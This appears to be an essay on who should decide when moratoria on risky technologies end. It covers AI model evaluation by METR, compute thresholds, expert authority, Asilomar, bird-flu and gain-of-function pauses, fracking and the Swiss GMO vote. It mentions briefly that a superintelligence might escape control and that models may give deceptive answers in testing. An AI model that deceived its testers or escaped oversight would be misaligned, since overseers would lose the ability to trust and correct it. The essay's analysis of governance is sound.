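METR answered one main question about one company in those weeks, and it did not try the unreleased models itself. Later assessments might go faster, because the evaluators would already know the company and could begin before a model was ready. But if research keeps accelerating, each new model may differ more from the last. It would be safer to start the clock when the evaluators receive what they asked for, and to stop it whenever the company withholds something.

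The plan has met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". A leading company can gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, which is a good reason for someone else to write the details. But this does little to justify rejecting outside inspection, because the present arrangement leaves Anthropic with more control over its evaluators than the proposed law would.

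### Why computing power is a poor test

A certifier also needs to know which systems to examine. The American bill and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose both rely on the amount of computation used in training, because officials can estimate it from chips and electricity and limit it before a model exists. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues that training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, used fewer than 10^26 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only above that figure, so it would apparently not cover them.

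A fixed limit also becomes looser every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient annually. If that continues, a model that takes 10^25 operations today will take

10^25 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23

in two years. The training run would then have fallen from ten times the level that Scher and colleagues would prohibit to less than a third of it. To keep prohibiting the same capabilities, regulators would have to divide the limit by six each year, and eventually it would catch university laboratories.

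Kaplan's evidence comes from inside a company that would have to obey such limits, and outsiders cannot fully check it. METR's findings support it, however, since METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the recent acceleration. Testing what models can do also has weaknesses, because Anthropic's models increasingly score close to the maximum on its benchmarks and nobody can test a model before it is trained.

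Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it is worth monitoring even if it is a bad measure of danger. A certifier could use it to decide which companies to inspect, and base the certificate on tests of the models themselves. Inspectors would also need a way to find a small company with an unusually good algorithm, which might not use enough computing power to attract attention.

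## Whether experts should decide

A certifier reports on a condition and leaves the decision to someone else. When the condition is safety, it is tempting to skip that last step and let the experts end the moratorium themselves. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Whether a technology is safe is a technical question.
2. Experts answer technical questions better than anyone else.
3. Whoever answers a question best should decide it.

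The argument that experts should decide whether a technology is safe is a narrow version of an old argument against democracy. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), sets out the general argument that political questions have true answers, that a small elite knows them, and that those who know should rule. The version about safety is more plausible, because hardly anyone thinks voters can work out how a virus spreads. It still depends on all three claims, and each has critics.

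### Is safety a technical question?

Some questions sound technical, but no experiment could answer them. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972), a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called these questions "trans-scientific" and gave the example of low doses of radiation. There is a true answer to whether 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that regulators then allowed the public, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. But finding it directly, with 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

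A letter replying to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva*, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that this mixes questions that are inherently unanswerable with questions that are unanswerable only because scientists do not know enough yet. The distinction matters for a moratorium because research can answer only the second kind. Whether a method of controlling today's AI models also works on much larger ones is probably a question of the second kind. The chance that a superintelligence escapes control once in fifty years may be of the first kind, since nobody can run the world a thousand times and count the escapes. Experts could only guess at the answer, though their guesses could still be better than other people's.

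The philosopher Richard Rudner made a different objection in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

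A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a technology is dangerous, *M* the cost of wrongly calling it safe, and *D* the cost of wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it safe is the better bet only if *p* × *M* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means that

*p* < *D* / (*M* + *D*).

Suppose two experts agree that *p* is 2%. One thinks a false assurance would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she sets the threshold at 10% and would call the technology safe. The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so he sets the threshold at 1% and would call the technology unsafe. They would give different answers to the survey question "Is it safe?" even though they agree about all the science.

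Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows that value judgements can change the data before anyone calculates a probability. It therefore isn't quite enough for scientists to report the probability and let others choose the threshold, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956. Douglas's main example is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some growths were borderline. A pathologist who worries most about missing a carcinogen will tend to call a borderline growth malignant, and one who worries about needless regulation will tend to call it benign. AI testers face the same problem when they decide whether a model's false answer was a deception or a mistake.

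The best reply to Rudner and Douglas is that the public can set the standard and experts can apply it, because people can have an opinion about how much risk is acceptable without understanding the technology. Aviation works roughly like this. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers work out whether a design complies.

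No legislature can rule on every borderline slide, but it can require the experts to do the analysis twice, once counting the doubtful cases as harmful and once counting them as harmless. If the technology meets the standard both times, the pathologists' values did not affect the result. If it meets the standard only once, officials know that they are choosing between values and can say so. If no experiment can answer the question, the experts should report that they cannot tell, and the moratorium's default rule applies.

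This reply preserves a large role for experts, but not the one the argument was meant to support. They would decide whether a technology meets a standard that somebody else had set.

### Experts with something to lose

The people who know a new technology best usually work on it. A virologist who has spent ten years on one kind of experiment needs that experiment to resume, and an AI researcher may own shares in a company that would profit from superintelligence. These interests can affect even an honest expert's judgement, because people notice flaws more easily in an argument for closing their own laboratory than in one for keeping it open.

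Experts' interests can also favor keeping a moratorium, since researchers who study a danger get more money and attention when it seems large. And scientists sometimes act against their own interests, as some biologists did when they stopped their DNA experiments in 1974. So a conflict of interest is a reason to check what experts say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed to use the interested experts and let others judge them. His "science court", which he suggested in 1967 and which a presidential task force worked out in more detail in 1976, would hear a dispute like this:

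1. Officials separate the factual questions from the question of what to do.
2. Each side chooses expert advocates, who may be as partisan as they like.
3. The advocates state their factual claims and cross-examine each other about the ones they dispute.
4. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, rules on the disputed claims and publishes its reasons.

The court would make no recommendation about policy. When the question is whether to end a moratorium, the court has a clear advantage over a survey, because an advocate who claims that a superintelligence would be controllable has to answer the best objections in public.

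Nobody has ever held a full science court. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota tried to arrange one in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on what it should consider. The farmers cared about whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their land, as well as about its effects on health. This suggests that Kantrowitz's first step, separating facts from values, can be hard to carry out. Rudner and Douglas would add that the two do not separate cleanly even when everyone wants them to.

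The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revives the idea in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) but replaces the scientist judges with a jury of citizens. Rival experts would still argue and question each other, but the main purpose would be to expose the assumptions and uncertainties behind their advice. Citizens are well placed to ask why a borderline tumour was counted as benign, but they are unlikely to notice a subtle error in a proof, and a polished advocate could mislead them. A moratorium could use both versions, with scientists ruling on narrow claims and citizens examining the remaining judgement calls. Both would be more convincing than a panel of insiders who reach agreement in private.

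### You might be correct, but what makes you boss?

The philosopher David Estlund would deny that experts should decide even if safety were purely technical and the experts had no interests at all. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones. But he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that those people may give orders, and he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking but has no right to take the cigarettes away.

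This rests on the view that forcing people to obey requires a justification all reasonable citizens could accept, and that reasonable citizens can doubt whether any particular group knows best. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund adds that he need not share those doubts, as long as some reasonable person could.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for authority than "because there are more of us". His point is fair, since a majority also imposes its will on people, and an ignorant one may do so disastrously. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, accepts that expertise alone gives nobody power over others, but argues that ignorance can disqualify people from holding that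 power.

Even if Caplan and Brennan are right about voters, they still need a way to identify the experts. *Authority and Expertise* argues that expert rule fails at this step. Following an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the question themselves. In a society with many outlooks, citizens who can't judge the question often can't identify an expert either, and those who can identify one will have good reason to trust different experts. No single group then has authority over everyone. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would face this problem, since Geoffrey Hinton signed it and other eminent computer scientists think its fears are overblown.

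A better reply to Estlund is that someone can appoint the experts. Estlund himself says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that legitimate bosses exist and that his question can have a good answer. "Parliament passed a law" is such an answer. Drug regulators can forbid the sale of a pill because legislators gave them that power, and legislators can take it back. A law could likewise authorise a panel of scientists to end a moratorium. The panel's authority would then come from the legislature, and its expertise would only be the reason the legislature chose it.

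The objection applies to a voluntary moratorium if the experiments could cause an epidemic, because scientists who restart them are deciding how much risk other people will bear. Otherwise, scientists who stop their own lawful experiments seem to need no permission to restart, since they have not imposed the pause on anyone else. Two groups of biologists have voluntarily stopped and restarted their own work, with rather different results.

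### Asilomar

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that the pause last until attempts had been made to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". It did not say who would decide when that point had been reached, but it called for an international meeting, and the decision was made there.

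The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants, including 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. People could attend only by invitation. Those invited were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, had special knowledge of the hazards, or were chosen by a session chair. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, finds that Berg seems to have largely made the selection himself.

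Critics of genetic engineering were missing from the Asilomar conference. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, and one of them asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who controls the direction of research, and was not invited. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent a document that most participants, one organiser recalled, "just read and threw away". But the group was also reluctant to attend. One member told an interviewer that putting a single left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up.

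David Baltimore, another organiser, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic alteration of human beings and of biological warfare, although he called recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology" for biological warfare. A working group had just drafted a call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left it out of the statement they put to the vote. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme using the new techniques. In the last session, some participants tried to add that certain experiments should not take place under any circumstances. Berg found a compromise that excluded them only with the containment "available today".

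The meeting did careful work within those limits. Its *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the estimated risk.

| Containment | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Experiments whose hazards are measurable and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
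| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

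In unscheduled workshops, scientists at the meeting sketched designs for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, working with toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products. The participants voted by show of hands, section by section, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most research could resume. A minority had opposed issuing any such declaration, including James Watson, who had helped discover DNA's structure and had signed the 1974 letter.

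The scientists acknowledged "ignorance" in their statement and did not claim to have shown that the work was safe. They called their classifications interim and asked for stricter protection at the start than later. This is a sensible way to resume under uncertainty, and it lets new evidence change the rules without another moratorium.

### What followed Asilomar

The NIH turned the scale into guidelines in 1976. According to Herzog and Parson, its director insisted on public hearings despite scepticism among scientists. At one hearing, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that people would think the researchers had a vested interest in the rules they were writing, and he suggested consulting more widely. The agency then published guidelines much like those the scientists had recommended. They applied only to federally funded research, but most biotechnology companies chose to follow them,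 partly to keep Congress from passing stricter bills.

Not everyone followed the NIH rules closely. In 1977 Axel Ullrich used an uncertified carrier molecule, and Yi's account of this is less favourable to him than Cook-Deegan's. Ullrich's laboratory discovered the breach on February 4 but went on studying the forbidden bacteria for some weeks before destroying them. Other scientists later suspected that the team had not done the experiment as published, because the work was finished only three weeks after the carrier named in the paper was certified. An observer in a neighbouring laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to copy the insulin gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

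Money was at stake in that race even before Asilomar. In November 1974, four months after the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming as inventors Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Stanford's lawyers said that neither man would benefit personally. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work and feared that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar and got no answer. Fourteen months later, Boyer co-founded Genentech, which avoided the guidelines on natural DNA by building its insulin gene from chemicals.

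None of this shows that the vote at Asilomar reached the wrong result. The containment rules slowed down the people who stood to gain, and researchers who wanted quick profits were unlikely to start a moratorium. But the participants should have been told about the patent before they voted, and a rule requiring them all to declare their interests would have had no drawbacks.

### Was it a success?

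Berg thought experts should decide. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) reports that researchers have done hundreds of millions of experiments since Asilomar without a documented hazard to public health. Berg also thought the scientists won the public's trust because they had raised the alarm themselves and because reporters were free to describe everything. The openness had limits, however, as the organisers asked the National Academy of Sciences to archive the tape recordings and forbid copying.

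The safety record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of the meeting's good judgement than Berg suggests. He concedes that there were few data at the time and that the people who saw no danger turned out to be right. The meeting was therefore too cautious, and the NIH began relaxing its rules on higher organisms by late 1978. Containment would have reduced the danger if it had been real, and since it was not, the rules caused only a few years of inconvenience. The scientists deserve credit for choosing a policy that would have been tolerable either way, but Asilomar does not show whether they would have chosen as well if caution had threatened to end their field.

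In 2015, when scientists were invoking Asilomar as a model for gene editing, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the meeting had narrowed the question to the risks biologists understood best, so everyone else had to defer to biologists. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." In a shorter piece for the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, they list three matters that Asilomar set aside and that later became public controversies: releasing engineered organisms into the environment, biological security, and the ethics of altering human beings.

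Berg's defence is that those possibilities were far off, while the planned experiments were not. A meeting of three and a half days could not have settled the ethics of altering children, and trying to do so might have kept it from settling anything else. But members of the public were already asking about the ethics. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a letter Berg received just before the conference from Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, reminding him that prominent scientists had urged the public to discuss the moral and political implications. Berg also later admitted to a less high-minded motive, and *Trust in Science* quotes him as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

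The critics are right that the scientists chose the question as well as the answer, and that their training did not entitle them to do so. But a wider agenda may not have prevented the later disputes. Countries that keep out genetically modified crops have accepted drugs made with the same techniques, as Berg points out. That suggests people were reacting more to particular products, and to who gained from them, than to who attended the 1975 meeting. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the lawyer Hank Greely sensibly concludes that there have been too few such episodes to say how well the method works.

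Berg himself doubted that it would work again. He thought disputes over embryos and modified crops involved too much economic self-interest and too many conflicts between deeply held values, and that only politics and majority rule could settle them. Superintelligence raises both problems on a larger scale and has no obvious equivalent of the weakened hosts.

### The bird flu pause

In 2012, bird flu researchers followed the same pattern with a much weaker procedure. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread among ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. They still trusted their own precautions. The Independent reported at the time that they stressed in their letter that their laboratories were safe and secure, while acknowledging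 the public's fears.

According to *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), the pause on avian flu transmission research was meant to provide time to explain the work's benefits, describe the measures that limited its risks, and let governments and organisations review their policies. The researchers could achieve the first two aims by publishing articles and speaking at meetings. The third required governments to review their rules but not to reach any particular conclusion, so all three aims could be met without anyone finding out whether the experiments were worth the risk.

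The researchers who declared the pause also judged whether its aims had been met. The pause was meant to last 60 days but went on longer. After almost eight months, leading researchers argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research* that the conditions had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, three of the principal investigators made that judgment. In January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the moratorium over in almost the same words.

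The scientists who ended the moratorium on bird flu research told colleagues in their letter not to restart work in countries that had yet to decide on conditions, so they were not claiming the right to overrule governments. This restriction covered the United States and any laboratory abroad that it funded. But they would not hold up research elsewhere until every government had decided. WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research* reports that Fouchier told reporters the American decision might take another one, two or three years, and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" His question was reasonable, and a fixed review date in the moratorium would have settled it.

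CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported several objections to the decision. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called it "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. He added that the year's official meetings had relied on handpicked panels, and that officials had never held the broader, Asilomar-style discussion they had promised. *Nature*, which had published the researchers' letter, agreed in an editorial that an independent assessment was still missing, but said that the claimed benefits had been better scrutinized during the year. Michael Osterholm, who trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka and wanted the research to continue, said that his concerns about less careful laboratories copying it had not changed in six months.

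Thomas Inglesby, an expert on biological threats, raised that worry when he asked whether people should feel anxious if ten more laboratories were doing such work in two years, or a hundred in five (WRVO, 2013). The risks from each laboratory would add up, as they would for several AI companies. A researcher who judges only a neighbouring laboratory will miss the combined risk, however expert the judgement.

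The letter's case for resuming was thin. The signatories argued that the benefits outweigh the risks because a transmissible virus might emerge in nature anyway. That threat is a good reason to prepare, but it justifies these experiments only if they improve preparation more than they increase the danger. Inglesby doubted that the experiments were needed for making vaccines or spotting a coming pandemic. The signatories may have been right, but they estimated neither the improvement in preparation nor the added danger. They also thought an enhanced version of the second-highest level of laboratory containment was enough, while noting that Canada required the highest. Canadian officials and the signatories could read the same studies and still disagree about how much protection the public was owed, which illustrates Rudner's point.

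Dratwa and Prainsack (2019), in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, observe that people who adopt a voluntary moratorium can revoke it whenever they like. The flu researchers could do so, but revoking their moratorium did not get all of them back to work. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the experiments that did not depend on American money. Kawaoka, whose work depended on NIH funding, had to wait for officials in Washington to finish their guidelines, and the federal funding pause followed in 2014.

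## Whether governments or voters should decide

A government can stop work that researchers want to continue by withholding money or a licence, as Kawaoka found. Officials can also see secret information about the risk, such as intelligence on foreign weapons programmes or test results that a company must hand over by law. And unlike virologists, ministers answer to voters, who can remove them at the next election if they end a moratorium recklessly.

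Lobbying weakens that accountability. Suppose that ending a moratorium would earn one company $1 billion and impose an expected loss of $20 on each of 100 million people. The public would lose $2 billion, twice the company's gain. But the company would be willing to spend millions to influence the decision, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $20. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

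A minister who fears that a rival country will get a technology first has a reason to end a moratorium early, and Amodei opposes a general pause on AI partly because of such competition. A new government can also reverse its predecessor's decision without any new evidence. These problems are easier to judge in real cases, such as the recent American pause on funding risky virus research and the recent English moratorium on fracking.

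### The American pause on virus research

The U.S. Government (2014) announced on October 17, 2014 that it would stop new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy following a "robust and broad deliberative process". The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The NIH initially stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

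Officials could only ask privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily, because the pause covered only federal funding. They repeatedly promised to consult life scientists, but the announcement included no plan to consult the general public.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, led the deliberation. *Overview of NSABB Working Group Draft Recommendations* (Kanabrocki, 2016) lists the board's tasks as advising on how to study the risks and benefits and recommending how the government should judge future proposals. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific then carried out the study, which took eight months. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the study's three parts: a numerical estimate of the risk from laboratory accidents, a partly numerical estimate of the risk from theft and misuse,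 and an assessment of the benefits.

Gryphon compared research on modified viruses with research on natural ones. This baseline was sensible because laboratories would keep handling dangerous natural viruses whatever the government decided. But the comparison showed only how much the experiments added to the risk. Officials still had to decide whether the total risk was acceptable, because a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may be tolerable while a 10% increase in a large one is not.

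In May 2016 the board met to finalise its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). It concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments was dangerous enough to need extra oversight, and proposed principles for judging those. The White House adopted most of the principles almost word for word in January 2017. That December the Department of Health and Human Services turned them into a review procedure, and the NIH lifted the pause. Reviewers had to ask, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely.

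Officials had planned six months for the deliberation and three for writing the policy, but each took about nineteen months. The delay frustrated researchers, but the pause continued by default, so nobody resumed the remaining projects when the planned time ran out.

The new procedure was less accountable than the process that produced it. Its reviewers approved experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it, and the public found out when the journal *Science* reported the approvals in February 2019. The NIH also chose which proposals the reviewers saw, from among those it wanted to fund. It had decided that coronavirus experiments it supported in Wuhan, China, fell outside both the pause and the later reviews, a decision that became notorious after the COVID-19 pandemic began there.

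President Trump restarted the argument on May 5, 2025, with an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, stricter rules from the previous administration were due to take effect the next day. Trump gave officials 120 days to revise or replace them and told agencies to suspend funding for such research at least until the new policy was ready. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that the public could now "say 'no, don't take this risk'" (Reason, 2025), though voters had elected the president and had not been asked about the research itself.

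The deadline passed in September 2025 without a policy, and Reason found signs that the NIH was still funding risky work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. It ends federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and for some research abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Earlier rules covered a limited list of microbes. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new rules depend on an experiment's possible consequences. This makes the new rules harder to evade but leaves more to the judgement of whoever is in office.

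The suspensions of 2014 and 2025 had essentially the same exit condition, a new government policy. The first ended when officials allowed the work subject to review, and the second when they refused to fund it at all. Between the two, the politics had changed because of the pandemic, which many Republicans blame on a laboratory leak. This exit condition requires officials to write a policy but does not commit them to any standard of safety, and the next president can replace the 2026 policy just as easily.

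### England's fracking moratorium

Fracking means pumping fluid into shale rock at high pressure to crack it and release gas. If the fluid reaches a fault, it can set off an earthquake. On August 26, 2019, fracking by the company Cuadrilla at Preston New Road in Lancashire caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, which the company had considered highly unlikely in its plan. The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, stopped the work.

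In November the energy secretary, Leadsom (2019), announced a presumption against further consents for fracking. This "effective moratorium" would last until there was "compelling new evidence" that addressed concerns about predicting and managing earthquakes. The authority had found that it could not confidently predict whether fracking would cause unacceptable tremors, in Lancashire or elsewhere. Leadsom did not define "compelling" or appoint anyone independent to judge the evidence. The announcement came less than six weeks before a general election, and the Conservative manifesto repeated the promise.

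Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drove up gas prices, and in April the energy secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, asked the British Geological Survey to review the science on earthquakes caused by fracking. Its geologists had three months and drilled no new wells. *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing* (Baptie, Segou and colleagues, 2022) concluded that forecasting large earthquakes "remains a scientific challenge". Some newer methods gave useful forecasts while a well was operating, but they did not account for earthquakes that happen after the pumping stops. Even with the best data, geologists could not find every fault capable of a magnitude 3 earthquake before work began.

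The international evidence did not settle the matter either. About 1% of fracked wells in the United States and Canada are linked to earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, but in some areas the figure is above 30%. Companies had fracked too few wells in Britain for anyone to know which figure was more relevant.

Liz Truss, the new prime minister, announced on September 8 that the moratorium would end. Two weeks later the business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, formally lifted it and published the geologists' review the same day. According to DrillOrDrop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022), the justification was that the war had made it in the national interest to accept "a higher degree of risk and disturbance". Rees-Mogg did not argue that the condition had been met. In the LSE's *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium*,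 Bob Ward objected that the decision did not seem to be based on the review, although he saw good reasons to prefer British shale gas to imported gas if companies could extract it safely.

Rees-Mogg also said that the country needed more exploratory wells to gather better data. Ball raises a similar objection about AI, and it has some merit, since after three years of moratorium the geologists were still working with data from the same two wells in Lancashire. But the government could have allowed a few closely monitored test wells and kept the moratorium for everything else.

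Ministers have a better claim than seismologists to decide how much risk to accept for energy security, because that is a political question. But the people living near the wells had not agreed to the risk. Truss had promised that fracking would need clear public consent. When Mark Menzies, the Conservative MP for the area around Preston New Road, asked how residents would show their consent, Rees-Mogg replied that it was "up to the companies to come up with packages" that would look attractive.

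The decision to lift the moratorium lasted 34 days. On October 19 a House of Commons vote on fracking became chaotic, with Conservative MPs unsure whether rebels would be expelled from the party. Truss resigned the next day, mainly because of a disastrous budget. Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium on his second day as prime minister. Shapps (2022) justified this in *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration* by citing the same geological review that Rees-Mogg had published when lifting it.

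Shapps, the new business secretary, also left the standard of proof unclear. He said the moratorium would end only with "compelling new evidence", the same phrase as in 2019. But he also promised to follow the evidence on whether fracking "acceptably manages the risk", and not to support it unless science "shows categorically" that it is safe. A company could plausibly meet the standard of acceptable risk, but hardly anyone could show categorically that drilling will never cause a damaging earthquake.

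Accountability worked here because Conservative MPs had to face voters who had read their manifesto, and it worked in time because no company could plan, license and drill a well in five weeks. If a government lifted a moratorium on superintelligence and a laboratory was ready to start training immediately, a new prime minister might take office too late to stop it.

Nobody has produced the compelling evidence since, and the Labour government now wants to replace the moratorium with a permanent ban. It introduced the Energy Independence Bill in November 2026 partly for this purpose, according to Holder (2026), in *Energy Independence Bill*. The moratorium covers only fracking that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid per stage or 10,000 in total, as DrillOrDrop's *Ban must “shut the door” on all forms of fracking* (2026) explains. Campaigners wanted the ban to cover smaller operations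 too, but Hayhurst (2026), in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, reports that ministers refused. Even the permanent ban may not last, since the party Reform UK has promised to back fracking if it wins power, according to the BBC's *What is fracking and why is it controversial?*

### The case for letting voters decide

People can't opt out of the risk from an escaped virus or an uncontrolled superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a risky treatment. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, so a majority vote may be the nearest practical substitute. A referendum would put the question directly to the people who bear the risk.

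A voter has little reason to study the question, because one ballot among millions almost never changes the result. The economist Anthony Downs made this point in 1957, and it applies especially to technical subjects. Someone could spend months learning about seismology and still have no noticeable effect on whether companies may frack.

Campaign spending can influence how people vote on a technology. In 2012 Californians voted on whether to require labels on genetically modified food. About 60% of voters supported the idea in September. Food and seed companies and their allies spent roughly $45 million opposing the measure, about five times what its supporters spent, and it lost with 48.6% of the vote. Some voters may have changed their minds because the opponents had better arguments, but most voters heard far more from the opponents than from the supporters.

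Voters are not always more cautious than politicians. In June 1976, within days of the California legislature passing its nuclear moratorium, the state's voters rejected a stricter measure by about two to one.

A referendum excludes many of the people at risk, including future generations. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US referendum on superintelligence would leave out almost everyone a disaster would affect. A government answers to the same voters, so letting it decide doesn't solve this problem, though it can at least negotiate with other countries.

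A majority can also impose a risk on a minority. Suppose that 60 people would each gain 1 unit from cheaper gas and 40 people near the wells would each lose 5. The vote would be 60 to 40 in favour, although the group would lose 140 units overall. A vote among the neighbours alone would go the other way, but it could block a project whose benefits to everybody else far exceeded the neighbours' losses. Paying the neighbours more than they lose would satisfy both groups when the benefits are large enough. Rees-Mogg's "packages" could have worked like this if residents had been free to turn them down.

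### Switzerland's vote on modified crops

Swiss voters chose a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops that has lasted twenty-one years. They approved it in November 2005, initially for five years, with 55.7% in favour and a majority in every canton, although the government and parliament had recommended voting no. Campaigners could force the vote because 100,000 signatures are enough to put a constitutional amendment on the ballot.

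The moratorium that voters approved stops farmers from growing genetically modified crops commercially but lets researchers go on studying them. According to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, it does not apply to field trials or to selling modified products as food or animal feed.

The government set up a 12-million-franc national research programme of about thirty projects. In 2012 the programme reported that the modified plants it had studied posed no particular danger to health or the environment, but that Swiss farmers would gain little from the varieties then available. Although the law exempted research from the moratorium, the work had been difficult to carry out. Masked activists damaged a trial of modified wheat in 2008, and a study of the trials' costs found that for every euro spent on research, the organisers had to spend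 another 78 cents on security.

By the time the programme reported, parliament had already extended the moratorium once. The Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"* (2008) proposed adding three years, and the government explained in *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) that this would allow time to develop the science. By 2013 the country was also supposed to have rules for keeping modified crops apart from ordinary ones. Parliament then extended the moratorium three more times, to 2017, 2021 and 2025. In 2021 the lower house voted 144 to 27 for the extension and refused to exempt gene-edited plants, according to GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021).

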